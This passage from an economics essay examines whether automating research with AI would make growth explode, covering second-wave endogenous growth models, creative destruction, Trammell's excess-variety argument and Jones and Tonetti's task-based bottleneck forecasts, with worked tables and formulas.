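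The table starts from quality growth of 1.67% a year and assumes a fixed capital–output ratio.

| Human share of launch cost, η | Initial growth | Infinity, λ = 1 | Infinity, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | Never | Never |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | Year 420 | Year 840 |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | Year 100 | Year 200 |
| 1 | 1.7% | Year 60 | Year 120 |

In the first row, machines can do all the work of launching a product. New products then absorb machine researchers just as they absorbed human ones. Growth rises once, from 1.67% to 2.5%, because extra output allows more variety, and quality growth does not change. If θ were 2 or less, even this gain from variety would make growth accelerate. In the last row, launching a product takes only human work, perhaps to persuade customers or a regulator. The number of products then stays constant while the number of research machines grows, so research per product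 rises with output and growth explodes as in Romer's model.

Every row between them also explodes, unless returns to research on each product diminish steeply. The second-wave mechanism therefore prevents an explosion under automation only if launch costs stop rising with wages. The models started with a different requirement. For human researchers, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues assume that launching a product always takes the same amount of labour, so the cost rises with wages, as do profits per firm. They note that if launch costs grew faster than profits, entry would dwindle, the number of firms would lag behind the population, and the growing research effort per firm would bring back the scale effect. If the labour needed to launch a product rose by 1% a year in a population growing at 1%, the number of products would stay constant and research per product would double every 70 years.

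There is reasonable evidence that launching a product takes a constant amount of labour. Peter Klenow and Huiyu Li find that revenue per American firm rises with productivity, both over time and across states, as expected if entry costs more when wages rise. Christopher Laincz and Peretto find that the number of American firms has grown in step with population, with roughly stable numbers of research workers in each. But growth would explode if this pattern continued after automation, because the number of firms would grow slowly with population while the number of machine researchers grew with output. To expect otherwise, we would have to assume that machines will take over launching products about as completely as they take over research.

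### How creative destruction limits innovation

In many growth models, whoever improves a product takes over its market until someone else improves it again. Economists call this creative destruction, and they call models built around it Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter. Creative destruction limits research even if the number of products never changes.

Suppose a patent earns a profit of π a year, the interest rate is r, and rivals replace the product at an average rate of x times a year. The patent is worth

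V = π / (r + x).

With a profit of $1 million a year and an interest rate of 5%, a patent that lasts 20 years on average is worth $10 million. If it lasts five years, it is worth $4 million, and if it lasts a month, about $83,000. Firms do research until V has fallen to the cost of an innovation, F. Setting V = F gives the rate of innovation:

x = π/F − r.

If an innovation costs $4 million, there is one every five years. Extra researchers do not change this rate if they cost as much as the existing ones. If a firm used them to innovate more often, its patents would in effect expire before they had earned back the cost of the innovations. This is the constraint that Trammell and Korinek describe.

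Cheaper research does raise the rate of innovation, however. If AI cuts the cost of an innovation to $400,000, the formula gives two or three innovations a year instead of one every five years. Each patent is then worth $400,000, the same as its cost. The rate of innovation has no upper limit in this formula if profits keep rising relative to costs, since a single month's profits could eventually cover the cost of an invention. The first Schumpeterian models also had the scale effect, even though they included creative destruction. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues list the 1992 model by Aghion and Howitt, along with Romer's, as one in which growth explodes unless population stays constant, since a larger market raises π.

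### Why models with only machines in research do not explode

Many Schumpeterian models are lab-equipment models with capital as the only research input. Trammell and Korinek trace this version to a 1998 textbook by Aghion and Howitt. The assumption is unrealistic, but economists could adopt it for convenience because it does not make growth explode.

The reason is that profits and costs rise together. When technology doubles, output and the profit from leading a market double too, but improving a more advanced product takes proportionally more equipment. In the example, π rises from $1 million to $2 million and F from $4 million to $8 million, so x is still one innovation every five years. The economy has twice as much capital and could put more of it into research, but no firm would earn back the cost of doing so.

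Suppose instead that doubling the technology level raises the cost of an innovation by only 41%, to $5.7 million. The ratio of profit to cost then rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and innovations arrive every 3.3 years instead of every five. The next doubling raises the rate of innovation again, so growth accelerates even though each firm's monopoly keeps getting shorter. Growth therefore stays steady in the lab-equipment models because the cost of an innovation rises as fast as the size of the market, which corresponds to β = λ in the general idea production function.

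### A model in which partial automation lowers growth

In the appendix to their 2019 chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe an economy in which AI speeds up only part of the research. Every innovation has two stages. First a new general-purpose technology appears, and then human researchers invent a product that puts it to use. Neither stage can start until the other has finished. If the first happens at a rate μ and the second at a rate x, an innovation takes 1/μ + 1/x years on average, and

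g = ln(step) / (1/μ + 1/x),

where the step is the factor by which each innovation raises productivity.

AI raises μ, which shortens the first stage, the wait for the next general-purpose technology. During that wait, nobody can replace the firm that made the latest product. Shortening it reduces what a new product earns, and fewer people choose to do research. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that if the first stage became instantaneous, human research would fall to zero and growth would end.

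Their equations do not lead to that limit. If the first stage takes no time, the condition for research to be worthwhile becomes the same as in the ordinary one-stage model, in which people do research and the economy grows. Research also cannot stop, because if hardly anyone did it, the owner of a new product would face almost no rivals and could expect a very long monopoly, which would bring researchers back.

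The table gives solutions to their equations, assuming that firms charge 11% above cost, the interest rate is 5%, each innovation raises productivity by 20%, and the second stage would take eight months on average if the whole workforce did research.

| Average wait for a new general-purpose technology | Workforce in research during the second stage | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30% | 2.51% |
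| 2.5 years | 15% | 2.59% |
| 1 year | 11% | 2.51% |
| 5 weeks | 9% | 2.42% |
| None | 9% | 2.41% |

Speeding up the first stage initially raises growth a little, because innovations get through it sooner. Speeding it up further lowers growth by almost a fifth of a percentage point, because the loss of human researchers outweighs the time saved. Partial automation can therefore reduce growth in this model, though only slightly with these values.

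Aghion, Jones and Jones add two qualifications. If AI can also do the second stage, the loss of human researchers no longer matters and growth can be explosive. If speeding up the first stage costs money, firms would have little reason to pay for it once the human research needed to complete each innovation was disappearing.

Imitation works in a similar way, since a copied product loses its profits just as an outdated one does. Aghion, Jones and Jones expect the effect to depend on how much imitation there is already. A moderate threat gives firms with few imitators a reason to innovate and stay ahead, but innovation is no longer profitable when copying is almost immediate. They suggest that inventors might then rely on secrecy instead of patents, because a patent discloses the invention.

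Firms may also use additional researchers to defend their existing markets. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell mentions a 2007 model by Dinopoulos and Constantinos Syropoulos in which more research capacity does not speed up growth because this rent-seeking increases with it. In principle, the work of AI lawyers could likewise offset the effect of AI researchers on growth.

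### Subsidies, public research and one very large firm

Entry and creative destruction limit research through the profits that private firms expect, so someone who does not need those profits could do more research than the market does. Which policy would work depends on what it pays for. In the calibration by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, the following policies change long-run growth, which starts at 2%:

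| Policy | Change in long-run growth |
|---|---|
| 10% subsidy for improving existing products | About +0.5 points |
| 10% subsidy for inventing new products | About −0.4 points |
| The same subsidy for both | None |
| Lower corporate tax | None |

A tax cut has no lasting effect because it attracts new firms until after-tax profit per firm is back where it was. A subsidy for all research fails for a similar reason. To have a lasting effect, the government would have to subsidize only improvements to existing products, which is hard if the same firms also invent new products and can relabel their spending. Even that targeted subsidy draws workers out of production, and growth drops by about 4 percentage points for a time. In the model, it does not make people better off overall, though it might if the model included the benefits of one firm's research to other firms.

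A general subsidy is more effective against creative destruction. Suppose, as before, that an innovation costs $4 million and yields $1 million a year. If the government pays half the cost, firms innovate about every two years instead of every five. If it pays 90%, there are two or three innovations a year, and research on the product costs almost $10 million a year, nearly ten times the profit from selling it. Rapid innovation is therefore possible even though it shortens monopolies, but the state has to pay for most of it. Such a program would soon run out of human researchers, but if machines did the research, the state could buy more of them as output grew.

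Public research avoids both brakes, because a public laboratory can give its results away, so it needs no monopoly, and it can choose which products to work on. If it spent a constant share of national output on a fixed list of products, its budget per product would rise with output, however many new products private firms launched. With machine researchers, quality growth for those products would follow Romer's equation and explode unless returns diminished steeply.

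One very large firm would have different incentives from many small ones. Suppose each innovation raises the profit from a product by 20%, from $1 million a year to $1.2 million. An outsider who makes the improvement gains the full $1.2 million a year, but only until the next innovation. A firm that securely owns the product gains only an extra $200,000 a year, but keeps it forever, which is worth $4 million at an interest rate of 5%.

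| Innovations per year | Value to an outsider | Value to a secure owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $8 million | $4 million |
| 0.25 | $4 million | $4 million |
| 1 | $1.1 million | $4 million |
| 10 | $0.12 million | $4 million |

When innovation is slow, competition gives firms a stronger incentive to innovate than secure ownership does, because a secure owner has little reason to replace a product that already sells. Once innovations come more often than every four years, the secure owner has more to gain, and its reward does not shrink as innovation speeds up. The slowing effect that Trammell and Korinek describe therefore depends on a market in which firms take products from one another. It would be weak if a single company owned both the AI researchers and most of the products they improved.

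Such a firm could also do more research on each product. Peretto's *Cost reduction, entry, and the interdependence of market structure and economic growth* models an economy of a few competing firms that each do their own research. When there are more firms, they divide the market and the research among themselves, so each loses economies of scale and growth slows. A dominant firm could reverse this by concentrating its researchers on fewer products, and in most second-wave models that alone would make growth accelerate, with or without AI.

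## Trammell's excess variety argument

In *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety* (2025), Philip Trammell, then an economist at Stanford, worked out how much society could accelerate growth by concentrating its researchers on fewer products. He found that almost every second-wave model, taken literally, implies that a society with a constant human population could reach infinite output as quickly as it likes, just by making fewer kinds of product. This result doesn't depend on machines, but it matters for automation because each way of avoiding it leads to a different prediction about AI researchers.

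Trammell started from Davidson's 2021 observation that a 2018 model by Peretto would usually produce hyperbolic growth if society fixed both the number of products and the total amount of research. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, his summary of the paper, Trammell reports that quickly shrinking the number of products makes output infinite in that model for any parameter values. As far as he could tell, neither the growth economists at Stanford, including Jones, nor the second-wave authors he wrote to had noticed the problem.

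### A one-off loss and a lasting gain

The first of the argument's two premises is that constant research effort on a product improves it by a constant percentage each year. Quality grows at g_Q = δ · (R/M)^λ, where R/M is research per product, so the same researchers achieve faster growth if they have fewer products to work on.

The other premise is that enough of the old products can make up for a lack of new ones. In the formula for total consumption, C = M^(1/(θ−1)) · Q · L_P, a smaller number of products M lowers consumption, but a high enough quality Q always compensates. This follows from θ being above 1. The models also need θ above 1 because otherwise a firm would never lose revenue by raising its price, so it would keep raising it and sell almost nothing.

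Dropping products therefore lowers consumption once but raises its growth rate for good. However large the loss, faster growth eventually makes up for it.

Suppose that in a toy economy θ is 4 and quality grows by 2% a year, with constant numbers of people and researchers. If the economy drops half its products and everyone who worked on them moves to the rest, consumption falls to (1/2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.79 of its earlier level. With λ = 1, quality then grows by 4% a year, and after about 12 years the economy catches up with one that kept all its products. With λ = 0.5, quality growth rises only to 2.8%, and catching up takes about 28 years.

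| Products reduced by a factor of | Immediate loss of consumption | Growth, λ = 1 | Years to catch up, λ = 1 | Growth, λ = 0.5 | Years to catch up, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 4% | 12 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 10 | 54% | 20% | 4.3 | 6.3% | 18 |
| 100 | 78% | 200% | 0.8 | 20% | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 2,000% | 0.1 | 63% | 3.8 |

Deeper cuts cause larger losses but recover them sooner, because growth rises with a power of the cut, while the time needed to recover a loss depends only on the logarithm of the loss.

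### Infinite output by any date

Now let the number of products shrink continuously and reach zero at a date T:

M = (1 − t/T)^k,

where society chooses both T and k. A higher k means that variety shrinks faster. With a constant number of researchers, quality grows at

g_Q = 2% · (1 − t/T)^(−kλ).

Integrating gives the logarithm of quality. If kλ is above 1,

ln Q = 2% · T/(kλ − 1) · [(1 − t/T)^(1−kλ) − 1].

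The logarithm of consumption, relative to its starting level, is this plus the loss from lower variety:

ln C = ln Q + (k/3) · ln(1 − t/T).

As t approaches T, the loss term falls towards minus infinity as a logarithm of the time remaining, while the quality term rises much faster, as a negative power of that time. Consumption is therefore infinite at T. T appears only as a multiplier in front of the bracket, so an earlier T delays the recovery within the period but cannot prevent it.

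If kλ = 1, both terms are logarithms, and the quality term outweighs the other only if T exceeds 16.7/λ years. If kλ < 1, quality is still finite when the last product disappears, and consumption falls to zero. But society can always choose a larger k, so infinite consumption is possible for any positive λ.

The table follows consumption for T = 10 years, k = 2 and λ = 1.

| Year | Products remaining | Quality growth | Consumption |
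|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2% | 1 |
| 5 | 25% | 8% | 0.77 |
| 7 | 9% | 22% | 0.71 |
| 9 | 1% | 200% | 1.3 |
| 9.5 | 0.25% | 800% | 6.1 |
| 9.9 | 0.01% | 20,000% | 18 million |
| 10 | None | Infinite | Infinite |

People would consume up to 29% less for several years and then have more than they could ever use. If society tried to do the same in one year, consumption would fall by 82% and return to its starting level only about two days before the year ended.

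The choice of θ affects how much consumption is sacrificed, but not the infinite result, because 1/(θ−1) only multiplies the logarithm in the formula, and the quality term outgrows the logarithm. At θ = 2, halving variety halves consumption, and catching up takes 35 years with λ = 1.

### A hundredfold gain

In February 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Trammell worked before joining the research organisation Epoch AI, published a working paper that makes the same argument with a less extreme experiment. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* estimates the benefit of permanently shrinking variety to early modern levels. Under standard assumptions, this would be worth as much as multiplying everyone's consumption by about 100 at every date.

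The toy economy shows how a change in growth can be worth so much. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and people discount future satisfaction at 4% a year. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues make both assumptions in their calibration. One extra percentage point of growth, forever, is then worth as much as 28% more consumption at every date. If society divides the number of products by m, the equivalent level effect is

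exp[ 2% · (m^λ − 1)/4% − (ln m)/3 ].

World population has grown roughly sixteenfold since 1500. If variety grew in proportion, m is 16, and the formula gives a level effect of about 700 with λ = 1, about 100 with λ = 0.9 and only 1.8 with λ = 0.5. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how quickly returns to research diminish. At λ = 0.5, halving variety would leave people about 2% worse off, because 28 years is a long wait at this discount rate, and only a deeper cut would make them better off.

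### Whole products and slow researchers

Trammell acknowledges that the infinity relies on two idealisations. One is that products form a continuum, so their number can shrink towards zero without ever reaching a single product. The other is that researchers can move instantly from one product to another.

Suppose instead that the economy starts with a million products and must keep at least one. Cutting variety to a single product reduces consumption by 99%. Growth can't rise any further after that, so output is finite at every date. With λ = 0.5, the remaining product improves at 2,000% a year, which makes up the loss in 12 weeks. With λ = 0.1, growth rises only to 8%, and making up the loss takes 77 years. The gains from cutting variety are therefore still large unless λ is small.

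If society retires 1% of its products each year and λ is 1, consumption never falls more than 3% below that of an economy that keeps them all, and overtakes it after 30 years. After a century, it is three times as high and growing at 5% a year. If λ is 0.5, consumption takes 60 years to move ahead. In both cases, it grows double-exponentially rather than becoming infinite at a finite date. Researchers would hardly notice such a slow reallocation of research, since many of them retire or change fields in any given year.

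Trammell therefore concludes that, even with these frictions, standard second-wave models imply that shrinking variety is extremely desirable. Society would also have to subsidise research on the remaining products, because researchers could no longer rely on monopoly profits to fund it.

### When old products cannot replace new ones

An economy with one product seems absurd mainly because nobody would want to live on that product alone, however good it was. It may be wrong to assume that quantity can replace variety.

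In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell describes a society that consumes only horses. He explains in an October 2025 interview with Epoch AI that more horses make its people better off, but only up to a ceiling below the living standard of a middle-class American today. No number of horses would persuade an American with the same preferences to give up everything else.

To see how this blocks the argument, suppose a quantity c of any product contributes c/(1 + c) to people's satisfaction, which is always less than 1. A hundred products at 9 units each contribute 90 in total. Fifty products always contribute less than 50, even if research makes them almost free, so no amount of growth could make up for cutting variety in half.

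Trammell answers that such preferences undermine what second-wave models are meant to explain. He argues that there is no straightforward sense in which growth has been exponential without a single quantity of consumption that both doubles when people have twice as much of everything and measures how well off they are. A reader of his summary objected that GDP growth is still exponential as a statistic, whatever it measures. Trammell agreed and sketched a model in which people get limited satisfaction from each product, the efficiency of making a product rises exponentially, and every product has a fixed labour cost. In that model, measured GDP per person grows exponentially when the population is constant.

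A growing population makes constant growth hard to sustain in the model. As people tire of existing products, they would give up more and more of them for a 1% increase in variety, so each 1% increase would add more to measured GDP than the last. To keep growth constant, new products would have to be harder and harder to make when first introduced, or their fixed costs would have to rise so that variety grew more slowly than population. Trammell considers these adjustments somewhat contrived, because the model works only if they are exactly the right size.

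This seems to me the best objection to the premises, since few people would accept unlimited horses in place of medicine. But it also implies that GDP is a poor guide to progress. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, concludes from Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, that technology could in principle accelerate by many orders of magnitude with little change in GDP growth. A second-wave model with these preferences could avoid infinite GDP, but we could still learn little from it about how fast automated research would advance.

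### Steep diminishing returns

Trammell finds only one second-wave model, Young's original, that avoids the problem under standard preferences. In that model, adding researchers to a product hardly speeds up its improvement, so society gains little by concentrating them on a few products.

The clearest case is a ceiling on quality growth. Suppose quality grows at 4% · r/(r + 1), where r is research per product and starts at 1. Halving variety then raises growth from 2% to only 2.7%, and consumption takes 35 years to catch up instead of 12. No cut can raise quality growth above 4%, so quality after t years cannot exceed e^(0.04·t). If variety kept shrinking towards zero within a finite time, consumption would also fall towards zero. At a discount rate of 4%, no cut in variety would make people better off, but at 1%, a tenfold cut would still be worth as much to them as multiplying consumption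 by about 2.4.

Logarithmic returns do not diminish steeply enough to avoid Trammell's result. If growth is 2% · (1 + ln r), dividing the number of products by m lowers the logarithm of consumption by (ln m)/3 and adds 2% · ln m to growth. Consumption therefore catches up with its path without the cut after 1/(3 × 2%) = 16.7 years, whatever the value of m. After that, a deeper cut always gives higher consumption, so consumption in year 20 would have no upper limit. Logarithmic returns are enough, however, to prevent a finite-time explosion when machines do only the research.

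With Young's log of a log, returns diminish steeply enough that second-wave economies are at most somewhat wasteful. To maximise consumption in year 100, society would immediately divide the number of products by about 150, and consumption that year would be 6.8 times what it would otherwise have been. At a discount rate of 4%, the best permanent cut removes about 39% of products and is worth less than a 4% increase in consumption.

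Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues use a power cost function with λ = 0.5, which on its own would let a planner gain without limit from having fewer products. Trammell and Jones pointed this out, so Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues capped how fast a firm can improve its product. With the cap, they expect that a planner would not always stop inventing new products, because concentrating workers on existing ones could raise quality growth only by a finite amount, while people would lose variety immediately.

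They do not estimate the maximum, but set it just high enough not to affect firms in the market. Its value matters for a planner, however. In the toy economy with λ = 0.5, a maximum of 4% means society would gain from cutting variety fourfold, but the gain is equivalent to only about 4% more consumption. With a maximum of 10%, society would cut variety 25-fold, a gain equivalent to 2.5 times as much consumption. A maximum therefore always removes the infinity, but it removes most of the waste only if it is close to today's growth rate.

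The market outcome in their model is efficient compared with the choice of a planner who takes the average quality of products as given. This seems to contradict Trammell's result, but average quality determines how good new products are when they start, and the planner ignores this benefit of faster improvement. Trammell's gain comes from permanently raising quality across all products, so the comparison does not include it.

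### Why research might have a ceiling

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues for a ceiling without relying on second-wave models. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they cannot double its productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

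AI researchers also cannot avoid the rounds by testing everything at once. Trammell considers an AI model with 10 trillion parameters, each limited to two values. Even storing every possible version with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

If such a ceiling is permanent, full automation leads at best to double-exponential growth, as in the earlier example with technology growing at 4%.

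The ceiling may not be permanent. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets researchers work together. Examples are a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. He treats effective research as the smaller of two quantities, the research available and the amount of research this technology can use. If the usable amount grows at least as fast as the available research after automation, the conventional models are right. If it grows more slowly, but still faster than ideas get harder to find, an explosion comes later. If it grows only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

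A rising ceiling also brings back the problem of excess variety. Suppose λ is 1, today's tools let each product absorb at most twice the research it now receives, and each doubling of quality raises this ceiling by 15%. Society could then cut variety just fast enough to keep research on every product at the ceiling. Quality growth would start at 4% a year, rise with the ceiling and become infinite after 125 years, with no more researchers than today. Society could no longer choose when this happens, but it would still forgo an enormous gain by not cutting variety. The second-wave explanation therefore works only if the ceiling rises very slowly or not at all.

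### A very wasteful economy

If returns to research do not diminish steeply, the second-wave models imply that economic growth has been what Trammell calls "insanely" inefficient, because hyperbolic growth was possible all along. Each entrepreneur needs a patent or trade secret, so researchers keep duplicating earlier work, and consumers get little more than a wider choice of similar products.

AI could then greatly speed up growth by organising research better. Trammell notes that the AI researchers would not need to build copies of themselves, or be smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. They would only have to coordinate well enough to work on a narrow range of products. In the toy economy with λ = 0.5, the existing number of researchers could raise growth from 2% to 20% by concentrating on 1% of products.

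The same idea appears in Trammell's work on parallel research. Human researchers can leave an AI company to start a competitor, but its AI models presumably won't. In a second-wave growth model, each departure creates another product that needs its own developers, so preventing departures would keep research concentrated on fewer products.

Even if AI researchers are perfectly loyal, twenty companies using them would still develop twenty rival products, and cheaper research might let a hundred more companies enter. The fast growth in this scenario requires the owners to coordinate, through a monopoly, a merger or a government programme. AI systems might make coordination easier, but nothing in the growth models explains why rival owners would choose it.

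Robin Hanson's blog post *Variety Is Shallow* makes a milder case that there is too much product variety. Hanson, an economist, argues that people choose distinctive products mostly to show off wealth and an identity they don't really have, and that having fewer products would save the fixed cost of supporting each one. Trammell doubts that a wish for unique possessions is the main cause of the variety, because there are also many brands of pencil, which few people buy to express themselves. He thinks entrepreneurs' need for a little market power is a better explanation. He agrees that society may get far too many trivially different products, but this would be ordinary waste, much smaller than the loss from missing a hundredfold gain.

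### Why has nobody tried it?

Trammell rejects the wasteful economy mainly because any country, firm or philanthropic organisation could have exploited it. Suppose a country has 1% of the world's researchers and assigns them all to 0.01% of the world's products. Each of those products then gets 100 times the normal amount of research. With λ = 0.5, the products improve by 20% a year instead of 2%, and after ten years they are six times better than they would otherwise have been. The country would not have to give up variety, since it could import everything else.

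Governments may miss good opportunities because they do not know which products to support and cannot easily keep the results from foreign competitors. The second problem is limited because ideas are nonrival, so a country can benefit from its own discoveries even if others copy them. If the possible gain were hundredfold, a country that captured just 1% of it would roughly double its consumption. It is hard to believe that every government and every rich philanthropist overlooked such a gain for generations, so the absence of any such experiment is good evidence against the models' assumptions.

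It is weaker evidence against moderate waste. At λ = 0.5 and a discount rate of 4%, halving variety is not worthwhile. A tenfold cut is worth about as much as a 37% increase in consumption, but consumption would immediately fall by more than half. A democratic government would have trouble defending that policy for the 18 years before consumption caught up.

### What Trammell concludes

Trammell considers steep diminishing returns much more plausible than a wildly wasteful economy. A limit on how fast any team can improve an assembly line does not seem "so crazy" to him. But his best guess is that most of the fall in progress per researcher comes from ideas getting harder to find, as in Jones's model. He gives the second-wave explanation some weight because many growth theorists accept it, though he suspects that their number is misleading because economists who believe that Jones solved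 the problem in 1995 have less reason to keep writing about it.

The 2026 working paper concludes more firmly that the growing number of products is not the main reason larger populations have not brought faster growth. It argues that steeply diminishing returns to research would rescue the second-wave models, but would also account for most of the missing acceleration, leaving little for product variety to explain. Under the 4% ceiling, for instance, even an unlimited number of researchers working on an unchanged set of products could only double the growth rate from 2%.

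The same puzzle does not arise when ideas get harder to find, provided that products share one stock of knowledge or λ/β is low enough. In Jones's model, researchers add to a single stock of knowledge that serves the whole economy, so dropping products would not concentrate their effort. Even if each product needed its own research, a positive β could remove the gain from dropping products. Suppose λ/β is 1/3 for every product and the population is constant. Doubling the research on a product then eventually raises its quality by 26%, which at θ = 4 is exactly enough to offset the loss from halving the number of products. With Ekerdt and Wu's ratio of 3/5, halving the number of products would eventually make people 20% richer, and society could again reach infinite output by shrinking variety towards zero fast enough.

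Forecasts of AI's effect on growth have relied almost entirely on semi-endogenous models. Trammell attributes this partly to the interests of a few people, including Jones, Davidson and himself. Second-wave models widen the range of outcomes in both directions. Output could stay finite at every date even after full automation, or it could explode with no more researchers than today.

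## Human tasks, data and resources as bottlenecks

Explosive growth requires machines to expand every input that research depends on. If one essential input cannot keep up, it can hold back growth even where returns to research do not diminish steeply. People are that input as long as machines can do only part of the work.

### The human tasks that remain

Aghion and colleagues model research as a large number of tasks, which might include choosing a question, running an experiment and interpreting the result. Let X be the amount of work done on a task and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If all tasks are equally important, the research input is

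R = [average of X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = 0.5 both exponents are −1, so R is the harmonic mean of the work done on each task and stays close to the smallest values.

Now let K machines do a share b of the tasks while S people do the rest. Each automated task gets K/b machines and each human task gets S/(1−b) people. At σ = 0.5, this gives

R = 1 / [b²/K + (1−b)²/S].

As machines multiply, b²/K shrinks towards zero and research approaches a limit of

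R = S / (1−b)².

For any σ below 1, the limit is S / (1−b)^(1/(1−σ)). Automation raises this limit for two reasons. If machines do 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people, and only a tenth of the tasks still hold research back. At σ = 0.5, research can increase at most 100-fold.

The table shows the research input per human researcher at σ = 0.5.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | 100 machines per researcher | 10,000 machines per researcher | Unlimited machines |
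|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 55 | 99 | 100 |
| 99% | 101 | 5,050 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 101 | 10,001 | No limit |

Automating the last 1% of tasks adds nothing when there are 100 machines per researcher, because people already have enough time for those tasks, but it almost doubles the research input when there are 10,000. Partial automation adds less when the elasticity is lower. At σ = 0.3, unlimited machines doing 90% of the tasks would raise research only 27-fold.

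### How fast machines take over

With β = 0, the growth rate follows the research input, so the outcome depends on how the human share of tasks shrinks. The next table assumes a constant population and plentiful machines.

| Tasks that machines take over | β = 0 | β above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks at once, then no more | Growth rate rises once | Technology gains a one-off lead |
| A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | Double-exponential growth | Constant growth |
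| All tasks | Infinite in finite time | Infinite in finite time only if λ > β |

Suppose growth is 2% a year when people do all the research, with σ = 0.5 and λ = 1. If machines take over half the tasks, research eventually increases fourfold and growth levels off at 8%. With λ = 0.5, growth levels off at 4%. If ideas get harder to find and λ/β is 1/3, the fourfold increase in research eventually makes technology 59% more advanced than it would otherwise have been, but long-run growth still depends on population.

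If machines instead take over a fraction q of the remaining tasks each year, the human share shrinks as e^(−qt), and the limit on research rises exponentially at the rate q/(1−σ). With β = 0,

g_A = g0 · e^(λ·q·t/(1−σ)).

At q = 2%, σ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a growth rate of 2% becomes 15% after 50 years and 109% after a century. Technology is still finite at every date, because people always do some of the tasks. With a positive β, the growing difficulty of research eventually offsets the growing research input, and growth settles at

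g_A = (λ/β) · q/(1−σ).

With λ/β = 1/3, that is 1.3% a year. Automation has the same effect here as population growth in Jones's model, because it steadily adds people to each human task.

On a fixed timetable like this, growth explodes in finite time only if machines eventually do everything. But better technology may also speed up automation. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology cuts the remaining human share by κ percent, so that 1 − b = A^(−κ). The limit on research then rises with A^(κ/(1−σ)). At β = 0, any positive κ produces a finite-time explosion, and the human share reaches zero only when technology becomes infinite. With κ = 0.1 and the other values as before, the explosion comes after 250 years. If β is positive, an explosion requires that λκ/(1−σ) exceed β and that the number of machines grow fast enough.

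This explains why two recent models with similar bottlenecks give different impressions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI in research, contrasts the slow growth that Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti predict with the singularity that occurs in Davidson and colleagues' model, despite bottlenecks, if automation is fast enough.

### Jones and Tonetti's accounting

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a task model to measure how much automation contributed to American growth. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what share machines did in each decade. For private business as a whole, the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

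Firms replace a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the gain comes only later, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

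Most of the growth in this calculation disappears because machine tasks become cheap while human tasks do not. Spending then shifts towards human tasks, so further improvements to machines matter less and less. This is a version of the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in computing. Chips now have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income paid for computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

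The 87% figure relies heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If tasks were automated at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti warned in their January version that this estimate was the key "weak link" in their results, their term for a task that holds back all the others.

Jones and Tonetti also take the elasticity of 0.3 from outside the model, using studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates are an upper limit for σ because they include some substitution that comes from firms automating further tasks.

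To illustrate what such a low elasticity implies, Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines become infinitely productive at half of all human work. Output would rise by less than a fifth. But that figure assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining human tasks, doubling the labour there, output would rise by almost half.

### Why growth accelerates slowly

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on a model in which automation spreads through both research and production, and new ideas speed up automation. If machines keep improving at the pace they have in private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are just 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant.

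Growth again explodes eventually if the loop gain is above 1. Jones and Tonetti show that it is roughly

loop gain = [0.5% + q/(1−σ)] / 3%,

where 0.5% is the assumed yearly improvement in people's own productivity, q is the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year, and 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. With q = 1.7%, the loop gain passes 1 at an elasticity of only 0.32. The estimates of the elasticity are too uncertain to show which side of this threshold the economy is on.

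The change between two versions of the paper illustrates this. The table describes the central case, in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

| | January 2026 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Loop gain | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| Long-run growth | Infinite in finite time | 19% a year |
| Income in 2060, compared with constant growth | 19% higher | 13% higher |

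The lower elasticity completely changes the long-run outcome but has little effect on the forecast for 2060. In the March version, even a model in which people always keep 3% of the tasks is indistinguishable for 75 years from one in which machines take over all of them.

The pace of automation matters much more for the next few decades. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would approach 10% by 2040 and income would become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people. In a later version, growth in this fast case reaches 13% by 2040.

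Diminishing returns to research, as well as bottlenecks, slow growth in these simulations. Jones and Tonetti set λ = 1 and β = 3, so ideas quickly get harder to find. With β = 0, both of their central cases would reach infinity in finite time.

### When machines can do every task

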